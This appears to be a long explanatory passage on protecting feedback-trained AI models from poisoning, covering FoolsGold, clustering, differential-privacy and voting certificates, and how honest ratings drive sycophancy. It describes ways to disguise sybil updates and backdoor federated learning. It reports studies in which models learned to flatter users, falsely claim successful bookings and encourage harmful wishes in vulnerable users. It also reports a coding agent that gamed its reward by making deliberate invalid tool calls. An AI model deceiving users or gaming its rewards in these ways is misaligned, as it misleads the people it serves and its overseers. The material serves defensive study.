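Fake accounts with one goal tend to send similar updates, and a defence can use this without knowing anything about the people. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, proposed a rule called FoolsGold. It adds up each source's past updates, then compares the totals for every pair of sources. In its simplest form, source i gets the weight

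αᵢ = 1 − the highest cosine between source i's total and any other source's.

Two fake accounts that push towards (0, 1) have updates with a cosine similarity of 1, so FoolsGold gives each a weight of zero. Ana's honest update, (0.6, 0.8), has a similarity of 0.8 with theirs, which would cut her weight to 0.2. FoolsGold raises it to 0.36 because the fakes' updates resemble each other more than hers resembles them. Further steps rescale the weights so that the most distinctive source counts in full.

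In a small system of ten honest devices, each device held pictures of a different digit. Without a defence, two fakes made the model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s. The FoolsGold defence prevented the attack even when the researchers added 990 fakes, because larger groups are easier to recognise. It did worst against a single attacker, which had no other fakes to resemble. In one test on network traffic, it also penalised an honest device for resembling the attacker.

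An attacker who knows the rule can disguise the accounts. Fung and colleagues describe adding random noise to one update and subtracting the same noise from another, so that it cancels out in the average. Clipping weakens the disguised push, because the noise takes up part of each update's allowed length. If that length is 1, an attacker who wants to push towards (0, 1) could send (0.8, 0.6) from one account and (−0.8, 0.6) from another. The cosine of the two updates is −0.28, so the accounts look unrelated, but the updates average to (0, 0.6), which is 60% of the push without the disguise. FoolsGold is designed to counter such tricks by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output.

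FoolsGold also has to see each update, which secure aggregation prevents. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. The test devices held different data, whereas many honest users of a chat service want the same thing. Thousands of people who dislike the same irritating habit would lose influence because they agree.

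A gentler option is to cap the influence of each cluster of accounts. The operator groups accounts that share a device, an address range, a sign-up time or an unusual pattern of activity, and gives each group a shared limit. If the service recognises all 1,000 fake accounts as one cluster and counts them as ten sources, the push returns to 0.001. But if the attacker splits them into 100 separate clusters of ten, the cap has no effect and the push is 0.1 again.

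Giving a cluster of m accounts the weight of √m sources is a compromise. A single cluster of 1,000 fake accounts then has a push of about 0.003, while the same accounts split into 100 clusters of ten have a combined push of about 0.03. An office with 100 honest employees on one network counts as ten people, which is unfair to them but better than being ignored. The operator should form clusters using evidence about who runs the accounts, not the opinions they express, so that users aren't penalized for agreeing.

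### When the people are real

None of these checks catches people who coordinate under their own names. Microsoft blamed a coordinated group of users for Tay's behaviour, and verifying their identities probably wouldn't have changed much. At the example service, 500 real people acting together can push the model by up to 0.05 a day.

Public consultations show how hard it is to judge such campaigns. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came through organised campaigns. According to SEATCA's *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, many vape users who wrote to an Australian inquiry repeated wording from a tobacco industry campaign. Yet about half of the submissions also mentioned benefits the writers believed they had noticed, such as easier breathing. *Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an opinion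 article in The Critic, defends the people behind most of the 18,480 responses to an EU consultation on taxing vaping products. Its author objects that campaigners dismissed them as pro-industry partly because they used the industry's terms.

Shared wording and a sudden surge of polished text are both weak evidence of bad faith. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports 84 cases in 11 countries where public bodies or other observers linked a sharp increase in requests to the public's use of AI. Many of those requests may come from real people with genuine complaints.

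When judging coordinated feedback to a model, it helps to consider what the feedback is about. If a patients' group organises 500 members to correct an outdated statement about their illness, the correction is valuable no matter how they coordinated. But if a company asks 500 employees to praise its product, the model's answers to everyone else become less honest, even though every rating comes from a real person and some may be sincere.

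The operator shouldn't settle questions of fact by counting supporters. Staff can treat the campaign as one argument made 500 times, check it once, and then correct the model or leave it alone. It can help to ask whether they would accept the change if a single trusted person had proposed it. On questions of taste, such as how long answers should be, the number of supporters matters, but campaigners aren't a random sample of users. The operator can ask a random group of users before changing the model for everybody.

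A campaign becomes an attack when the participants deceive the operator, for example by rating answers they never read or by hiding that someone pays them. The British government required respondents to its vaping consultation to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. Officials summarised these respondents' views but disregarded them when setting policy. A chat service could likewise let organised groups openly submit corrections, which staff would read but which would never enter training automatically. Honest groups would lose nothing by declaring themselves, but a dishonest group could still pose as ordinary users.

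### What stronger checks cost honest users

Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos said, in response to the British study, that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. Losing honest users can weaken the defence, because the remaining fakes then make up a larger share of the sources. Suppose the example service has 9,000 honest sources and 1,000 fakes, and a new check blocks 90% of the fakes but drives away 20% of the honest users. The attacker's share falls from 10% to 1.4%. If the check blocks only half of the fakes and drives away 40% of the honest users, the share falls only to 8.5%, and the service loses 3,600 people's feedback.

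An identity check can even help the attacker on sensitive or rare subjects. In the earlier example, 15 honest people and 20 fake accounts gave one item each about a small company. Suppose the check blocks ten of the fakes, but ten of the honest people are employees who won't criticise the company once the service knows their names. The attacker's share of the feedback rises from 57% to 67%. People without identity papers, a bank account or a phone of their own are also likely to drop out, so the model will learn less about what they need.

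Document checks also create a privacy risk. A chat service may hold conversations about health, debt or crime, and if it stores passport details with them, a single leak exposes both. The operator can reduce this risk by having another organisation do the check and return only a yes or no, or by accepting personhood credentials.

The operator can also let unverified people keep giving feedback but cap their combined weight. If all unverified accounts at the example service share 1% of the weight in each round, even a million fake accounts can push the model by at most 0.01 a day. Honest people who can't or won't verify themselves share that 1% with the fake accounts, so a large attack could leave them with almost no influence. To keep hearing from them, the operator can recruit paid testers from the groups that the check excludes and compare their reports with verified users' feedback.

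## Proving that a few sources cannot change the result

Most of the evidence that a defence works comes from attacking it, and a better attack can overturn that evidence, as PoisonedFL did for clipping and the median. A few training methods come with a proof, often called a certificate, that covers every possible attack by up to k sources. Clipping's limit also holds for every attack, but it applies only to the model's parameters, while a certificate applies to what the finished model does. However, k is usually small.

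### User-level differential privacy

Differential privacy makes the result of training nearly the same whether or not any one person took part. This limits both what anyone can learn about that person from the trained model and how much that person can change the model.

Training must involve some randomness, so that the same data could produce many different models. Take any outcome, such as "the model repeats a false claim about the company". User-level differential privacy guarantees that, for every outcome and every source,

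P(outcome with the source) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the source) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which one source can change a probability. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare results that break this limit.

Clipping and noise together provide the guarantee. Clipping ensures that one source changes the sum of the updates by at most C. If the operator's software adds noise with a standard deviation of σC to each parameter of that sum, the noisy sum follows the same bell curve with or without the source, shifted by at most C. Let x be the distance of the result from the centre of the curve without the source, measured in the direction of the shift and in units of C. At that point, the ratio between the heights of the two curves is

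e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²)).

With σ = 4, the ratio exceeds e only when x is above 16.5. Even with the source present, this happens about 0.005% of the time, so one round satisfies the guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00005.

To cover several hostile sources, add them one at a time. The first can raise a probability p to at most e^ε p + δ. The second can raise that to e^ε(e^ε p + δ) + δ, and so on. After k sources the limit is

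e^(kε) × p + δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The table ignores δ and starts with an outcome that has a 1% probability without the attacker.

| Hostile sources | Highest probability with ε = 1 | Highest probability with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 5 | No useful limit | 1.6% |
| 10 | No useful limit | 2.7% |

For five sources and ε = 1, the formula gives 148%, which rules out nothing. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00005, the δ term can be ignored for three sources but reaches 64% for ten. If the guarantee covers only adding or removing a source, an honest source that an attacker takes over counts twice, because the attacker removes one set of data and adds another.

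The guarantee also covers anything the operator later computes from the protected model. If it holds for a reward model, it also holds for a chat model trained on the reward model's scores, as long as the operator doesn't use the same feedback again. Clipping alone doesn't guarantee this for the chat model.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, convert the group bound into the number of hostile users that can't change one answer. Suppose the operator trains many models with fresh noise and averages their confidence in each answer. If the leading answer has average confidence a and the runner-up has b, then, ignoring δ, no k users can change the winner as long as

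k < ln(a/b) / (2ε).

The factor of 2 appears because the attacker can lower one confidence while raising the other. With confidences of 90% and 10% and ε = 1, the limit is 1.1, so the certificate covers one hostile user. Covering ten hostile users would require ε below 0.11.

In a test with 200 users and pictures of two handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues could certify answers against at most about four hostile users, with ε at 0.63 and the model still 97% accurate. More noise strengthened the guarantee but made the model less sure of its answers, so beyond a certain point the number of hostile users they could certify against fell. It also fell when users' data differed. The researchers estimated the model's confidence by averaging over 1,000 trained models, which would be expensive for a large chat model.

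The noise also makes learning harder. At the example service, σ = 4 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0004 to each parameter of the average update. Across 20 million parameters, that noise has a length of about 1.8, whereas the average of the clipped updates can't be longer than 1. The model can still learn, because much of the noise cancels out over time. But protecting against ten sources requires ε = 0.1, which takes about ten times as much noise.

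Repeated rounds weaken the guarantee because each one gives a source another chance to affect the result. If every source contributes daily for a year, the noise has to be √365, or about 19, times as large to keep the same ε for the whole year. If each source could contribute on only three days, the noise would have to be only √3, or about 1.7, times as large, so a cap like Gboard's greatly reduces the noise needed. The guarantee also treats each account as a separate source, so for one person with ten accounts, ε is ten times as large.

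### When the noise comes from the users' devices

Some systems use a different kind of differential privacy that gives no such protection against hostile sources. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning in which each honest device adds noise before sending its update. This protects individual training examples from a curious server, but a hostile device can ignore the procedure.

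The researchers tested their backdoor attack against six defences meant to detect suspicious updates. With 20% of devices hostile, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. The noise helped the attackers because it made honest updates so irregular that hostile ones were hard to distinguish. In further tests with randomly chosen devices, the attack succeeded 81% to 98% of the time when 10% of devices were hostile, and less often and less consistently at 5%.

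These results are consistent with the group bound, which requires a trusted server to clip each source's whole update and add the noise. Li and colleagues point out that if only the server adds noise, the attackers have no device noise to imitate. When they added server noise on top of the devices' own, the attack's success on handwritten digits fell from 99.9% to 42%, but the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, about the same as guessing. In this test, honest updates carried both layers of noise, while hostile ones carried only the server's.

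An operator who relies on differential privacy to stop poisoning has to check who adds the noise, whether the guarantee covers a whole source or just one example, and how large ε is. Li and colleagues used ε = 20 on their harder image tasks to keep the models useful. At that setting, a single example could multiply the probability of a training outcome by up to 485 million, so the guarantee is practically worthless against poisoning, though it may still have some value for privacy.

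### Partition and vote

The operator can also get a guarantee by dividing the sources into G groups, training a separate model on each group and giving users the answer that most of the models produce. A hostile source can corrupt only its own group's model.

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for an answer. In the worst case, every hostile source is in a different group and switches that group's vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. Nineteen sources can reduce the result to 51 to 49, which leaves the answer unchanged. Twenty can force a tie. In general, if the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the certificate covers

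k = the largest whole number below (a − b)/2.

If ties go to the leading answer, it also covers k = (a − b)/2 when that is a whole number.

The proof holds even if the operator's data is already poisoned. If the operator sees a vote of 70 to 30 and at most 19 sources are hostile, the models would have chosen the same answer without those sources. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the proof also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned data.

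Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, applied this method to training examples instead of sources. They could certify at least half of the test answers against more than 500 inserted examples on handwritten digits, but against only nine on small pictures of objects, a harder task. With a quota of five examples per source, those guarantees would cover 100 hostile sources for the digits and only one for the pictures.

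Without a quota on each source, proving that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change the result is of little use, because a hostile source can poison as many examples as it likes. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore assigns whole sources to groups, using a fixed calculation on each user's permanent ID. The researchers divided 1,000 simulated devices into 500 groups and assumed that 100 devices were hostile. For 81% of the handwritten digits in the test set, they could prove that the vote among the groups' models would still be correct under any attack by those devices.

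More groups allow a larger k, but each model then learns from fewer people. With 100 groups, even a unanimous vote is safe against only 49 sources. At the example service, each group would have 100 sources, so the ten attackers could corrupt at most ten models. But the 15 people who correct a mistake about a small company would be spread over at most 15 groups. At least 85 models would be trained without the correction, so the mistake would win the vote.

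*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) keeps the basic idea but strengthens the certificate by using each example in several models, in a carefully arranged pattern. There may be little left to gain. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

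### Why voting is harder for free text

Voting works best when there are only a few possible answers. If 100 chat models explain how to clean a kitchen, they may give the same advice in 100 different wordings, each with one vote. The models can instead vote on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But changing an early token changes the context for every later one, so the certificate for a whole answer covers no more sources than the certificate for its weakest token.

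Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, measured how many tokens of an answer such certificates cover. They divided a set of preference comparisons into 20 groups and trained a chat model on each with DPO. On average, the basic method guaranteed about the first six tokens if an attacker could alter one comparison, and less than one token if the attacker could alter nine. Adding a run-off between the leading tokens extended the guarantee for one altered comparison to about eight tokens.

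It is easier to guarantee that a model won't give one particular harmful answer, because the attacker needs to collect votes for specific words. This guarantee held for 20 to 25 tokens with one altered comparison, and for eight or nine tokens with nine altered comparisons. Because these figures are based on comparisons rather than sources, a source that supplies five comparisons counts five times.

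Voting can also help when there is no certificate. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons with an attack that targeted names such as Tesla and Starbucks. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but less than 6% against a vote of 20 models.

The certificates were much stronger when the models had to choose a software tool, which is closer to classification. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models on 100 examples each. In the median case, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the vote select a different valid tool request. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model.

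Recommendations are another intermediate case, because a list can be partly right. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts any existing recommender so that at least r of a user's N recommendations stay the same under attack, where r depends on the number of fake users. The guarantee is meant for attacks that lower the overall quality of recommendations. If r is seven and N is ten, three places remain unprotected, and someone who wants to promote a single product needs only one of them.

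### What the groups cost and what they assume

Training G models need not take much more computation than training one, because each source's data goes to only one group. Storage is manageable if the groups share a base model and train only a small set of added parameters. At 40 megabytes per group, 100 groups need 4 gigabytes. Most of the extra computation comes from answering, since every question has to go through every model. Ghitu and Wicker saw the response time rise from 0.3 to 150 seconds when they ran 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the computation. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54%.

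Partition and vote can limit hostile sources' influence on an online learner through years of daily rounds. If every source stays in the same group and each group's model always starts from its own previous version, ten hostile sources can corrupt no more than ten models. This limit holds only if the operator never merges the models or reshuffles the groups. If the groups changed every day, ten sources could reach all 100 models within ten days.

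Accounts that the attacker opens later still count towards k, including replacements for ones the operator has closed. In the worst case, an attacker needs just 20 accounts to overturn a vote of 70 to 30, which would cost about $5 in American phone verifications. In practice, one account would have trouble taking over a group of 100, especially if the operator also clips updates, but the certificate doesn't cover that case. In their paper on the PoisonedFL attack, Xie and colleagues object that the accuracy these methods can guarantee drops to zero with a moderate number of hostile devices. At the example service, 1,000 fake accounts would put about ten in each group and leave no certificate.

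### Training by comparison

Votes can also be held during training, with a single model. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained model and uses a search program to propose small changes to its parameters. In each round of the simplest version, the changed model is compared with the best one so far, and whichever wins a majority of user votes or test questions is kept. The program never computes a gradient from anyone's data and receives only the winner of each round.

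A small group can change the result of a round only if the other votes are nearly tied. Suppose there are s independent votes and the attacker can change m of them. The original count must then be within m votes of a tie, which leaves 2m + 1 possible counts. Labiad and colleagues multiply this by an upper limit on the probability of any one count, then by the number of comparisons, b. Their published limit on the chance that the attacker changes the final model is

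(2m + 1) × b / √(2πs).

This is too low by a factor of two. With two votes, for example, their formula puts the chance of a tie at no more than 28%, but two fair coin tosses split evenly 50% of the time. The corrected limit is

2 × (2m + 1) × b / √(2πs).

If all 10,000 sources at the example service vote and the attacker controls ten, then s = 10,000 and m = 10. For one comparison, the corrected limit is 16.8%, not the published 8.4%. The limit assumes the worst case, in which users like both models equally. If 51% of them prefer the new model, the chance that the count is close enough for ten votes to matter is about 2.3%. The attacker therefore has the most influence over changes that honest users hardly care about, which could include a claim about an obscure company.

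The method can improve a model with few comparisons. Labiad and colleagues used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 7,473 school maths problems. In one experiment, accuracy on new problems rose from 54.4% to 60.0%. But with 150 comparisons on that training set, the limit is above 100% even if the attacker can change only one vote per comparison. Reducing it to 10% for an attacker with ten votes would take about 630 million votes per comparison. The proof also treats the votes as independent, which suits new votes from different users better than a fixed set of reused problems.

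An attacker who changes the outcome can only choose between models that the search program proposed. With two choices per round, b rounds can lead to at most 2^b final models, so nobody can insert an arbitrary update. But the theorem doesn't limit how bad the attacker's choice could be.

The limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds. At the example service, with one comparison a day, it passes 100% on the sixth day. It also depends on each source having only one vote per comparison. With 1,000 fake accounts, it is far above 100% for the first comparison.

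## When honest feedback makes the model worse

The limits described so far protect a model from a few sources with too much influence. A model can also get worse when thousands of people rate it honestly and none of them has too much influence. If most of them reward the wrong behaviour, the model learns it. The best-documented result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

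### How equal votes can still move a model the wrong way

Suppose that raising one parameter of the example service's model makes its answers more flattering. Of the 10,000 sources, 60% like flattery and send +1, while 40% dislike it and send −1. The average update is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Clipping at 1 changes nothing, because no update is longer than 1. In one day, honest users move the model 200 times as far as the attacker's ten sources could.

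A robust rule can make this worse by reducing the influence of the minority, which is all that slows the drift here. The median of the 10,000 values is +1, so the model drifts five times as fast as with a plain average. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 10% keeps 5,000 positive values and 3,000 negative ones, which gives +0.25, compared with +0.2 for the plain average.

Partition and vote has the same problem. If the operator randomly divides the sources into 100 groups of 100, about 97 groups will have a majority that likes flattery. If each group's model follows its majority, the flattering answer wins by 97 votes to 3, and the certificate guarantees that 46 hostile sources could not change that result.

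Training can also turn a modest majority's preference into something the model does almost every time. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its answers, and the reward model always scores flattering answers slightly higher because slightly more people like them. The operator generates four answers to each prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. At least one of the four is flattering 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). If the model learns to flatter that often, the next round raises the rate to 56% and the one after that to 96%. These rates would be the same whether 51% or 60% of users preferred flattery.

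*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version. When training changes a model only slightly, the model agrees with users' false beliefs more often if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can cause the same increase, even if correcting answers score higher on average.

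### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, a longer account published on 2 May, describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably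 amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

Neither explanation mentions fake accounts or an organised campaign. Limiting each person to one rating would probably have changed little, since the ratings that favoured agreeable answers came from ordinary users.

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it favoured a model that OpenAI had trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial results.

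Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic, but it won the user trial because people returned more often. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The trouble may have started before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March the company's leaders were already getting emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

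By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

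### Ratings that reward the pleasant over the true

This kind of drift happens partly because people give higher ratings to advice that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or did not. People who used the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. In a second experiment, 804 people read about invented conflicts, and flattery had larger effects on their judgement and the same effect on their ratings.

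Real product ratings show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They used software to flag those that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by agreeing that an imagined persecution was real or scripting someone's messages to a partner. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

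Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Their ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its value judgements, often with regret. But the ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, probably because those users didn't know it was false. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer, because each rating applied to a whole conversation.

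Shapira and colleagues looked for the same bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and, for each one, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the reply, because that person may share the misconception. In chat products, almost everyone who presses a thumbs-up button is rating a reply to their own question.

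A reward model that learns from more than raw ratings can avoid some of this bias. Sharma and colleagues took one that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and tested it on 360 prompts designed to draw out the kinds of harmful answers they had flagged. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how often the harmful kinds appeared.

### People who rate and people who don't

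Most ratings may favour flattery even if most users dislike it. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 30,000 like flattery and 70,000 don't. If 9% of the first group and 3% of the second leave one rating each, the service receives 2,700 ratings for flattery and 2,100 against. Flattery then gets 56% of the ratings, although 70% of users dislike it. A per-user quota doesn't correct this, because nobody has rated more than once.

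The rare hearts that Han and colleagues used at Meta came mostly from emotional conversations, requests for recommendations and help with personal writing. People often added one as they finished a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

The researchers then compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test with at least a million prompts for each. In training, they gave the hearts a weight of 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third, and gave helpfulness and safety a combined weight of 1 in all three.

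| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye over and over to people who were still talking. Both versions that learned from hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, though users hadn't requested shorter conversations. The model had learned when people tend to leave hearts rather than what makes an answer good.

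The mix of people who leave ratings can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations made up a growing share of rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible reason is that models make fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, and emotional conversations make up more of the rated ones that remain. Such a change in who leaves ratings could make an online learner drift even if its users' opinions stayed the same.

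An operator can check for this by asking a random sample of users what they prefer. If most of them reply, a sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of users with a given preference to within about five percentage points. If the survey results differ from the ratings, the operator can give more weight to ratings from groups that rarely leave them.

### A model that shapes the feedback it receives

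A model can also earn good ratings by changing what users know or want. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play the users. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, talk to these simulated users, who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They then trained the model on the ratings with KTO and repeated the process. They built four settings in which a harmful answer could earn a good rating.

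| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip with a tool that always fails | A booking that appeared to succeed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the dangers, so more users tried it |
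| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

It seems unrealistic that every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only some users who could be manipulated into giving good ratings. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

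The other 98% of ratings didn't prevent this, because they came from conversations in which the model behaved well. At the example service, 2% would be 200 honest people, none of whom exceeded any limit. The result resembles a backdoor that a certain type of person triggers, except that no attacker planted it.

The researchers tried two remedies during training. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having a second language model remove conversations it judged harmful often helped, but no version of this filter worked well in every setting. In the booking test, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

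Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to identify the harmful models. After training on safety data, the models scored better on these tests, but their behaviour in the therapy setting had barely improved. An operator who relied on the scores could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The study's main weakness is that its users weren't real, and Williams and colleagues call their setup for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. Nobody knows what proportion of real people would reward such answers. But even if only 2% of users were vulnerable, a service with millions of users would have tens of thousands of vulnerable people, so an operator can't dismiss the risk just because most users are sensible.

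Jackson and colleagues describe a milder case in a real product, where Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid bad ratings. The training software used to discard any attempt in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. When the engineers noticed that it was making fewer and fewer edits, they changed the reward.

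### Tests and judgements that don't depend on ratings

An operator needs evidence other than the ratings to detect this kind of drift. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The reward model therefore forecasts popularity well, but it would give a flattering model a high score for the same reason users do. The researchers recommend combining it with checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

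For questions with known answers, the operator can test for sycophancy with a method that Shapira and colleagues borrowed from earlier work. Testers ask a question once neutrally and once with a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X is wrong. The model is being sycophantic if it is right the first time and agrees with the mistake the second time. The rate of sycophantic answers should stay level from one release to the next.

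Personal advice can't be checked against a list of correct answers, but the operator can compare the model's judgments with those of people who have no stake in the matter. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases.

Tests also need to cover the users most at risk. If a model gives harmful advice in 80% of its conversations with 2% of users, harm will appear in just 1.6% of conversations in an overall test. Williams and colleagues found this kind of pattern by giving the model the same request from users with different backgrounds. An operator can do the same with types of requests from the training data, since the model learned the behaviour there.

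Another option is to wait before judging a response. Cursor checks whether Composer's edits are still in the user's code later, which a pleasant reply is less likely to influence than an immediate rating. A chat service could ask people a month later whether they were glad they had followed its advice. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that this would reveal actions people regret but miss false beliefs, so experts need to check factual claims.

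Whether people come back is a poor measure of whether a model helps them. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. In simulated conversations, choosing replies only by how much users would agree with them produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that came from a balanced mix of 26 signals, so a team tracking only retention would hardly have noticed the difference. Policies that rewarded agreement and similar signals also led users to write shorter messages, and signs of distress became rarer because users were revealing less.

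The balanced mix included signs of progress, such as whether the user gained an insight, and penalised complaints. In a live test, a version trained on such a mix improved both retention and signs of therapeutic progress. Long-term measures can therefore be useful if they include some evidence that the product is helping.

### Capping the weight of user feedback as a whole

An operator can also limit how much all user feedback together counts in training. Suppose user feedback has a share w of the total weight, and judgements by trusted experts have the rest. User feedback pushes the model towards flattery by u, and the experts push it away by e. The combined push is

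w × u − (1 − w) × e,

which stops favouring flattery when w is below e/(u + e). In the 60/40 example, u is 0.2. If e is 0.05, user feedback can have up to 20% of the weight before the model starts to drift. If the operator had combined the users' updates with a median, u would be 1 and the highest safe share would fall to less than 5%.

The formula also shows that a cap fails if the experts never consider flattery. In that case e is zero, and even a small weight on user feedback makes the model more flattering over time. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that its main reward signal had been holding sycophancy back until other changes weakened it. The operator should therefore add up every signal that comes from users, including retention and memory, and check the total whenever any part of the training changes, including the range of a score, since doubling the range has the same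 effect as doubling the weight.

A cap on the length of the combined update is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on how the scores are scaled. After combining the users' updates, the software can shrink the result to a length of at most 0.05. This would cut the daily drift in the 60/40 example from 0.2 to 0.05, but that still adds up to about 18 in a year, so the operator also needs to limit the model's total distance from a trusted reference model.

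Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score, though they haven't tested this. A needless goodbye then could not make up for an unhelpful answer.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's mistake. With β as the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the smallest λ that prevents agreement from increasing is

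λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative,

where m₁ is the average of e^(score/β) for the original model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average for its correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.4 more than every correcting one, λ is 0.4. The hard part is recognising agreement reliably, since a model can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. A model under training may also find forms of agreement that the detector misses.

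Like the cap on a single subject, a low cap on all user feedback slows honest corrections, so staff need a separate way to apply them.

### Giving someone the power to stop a release

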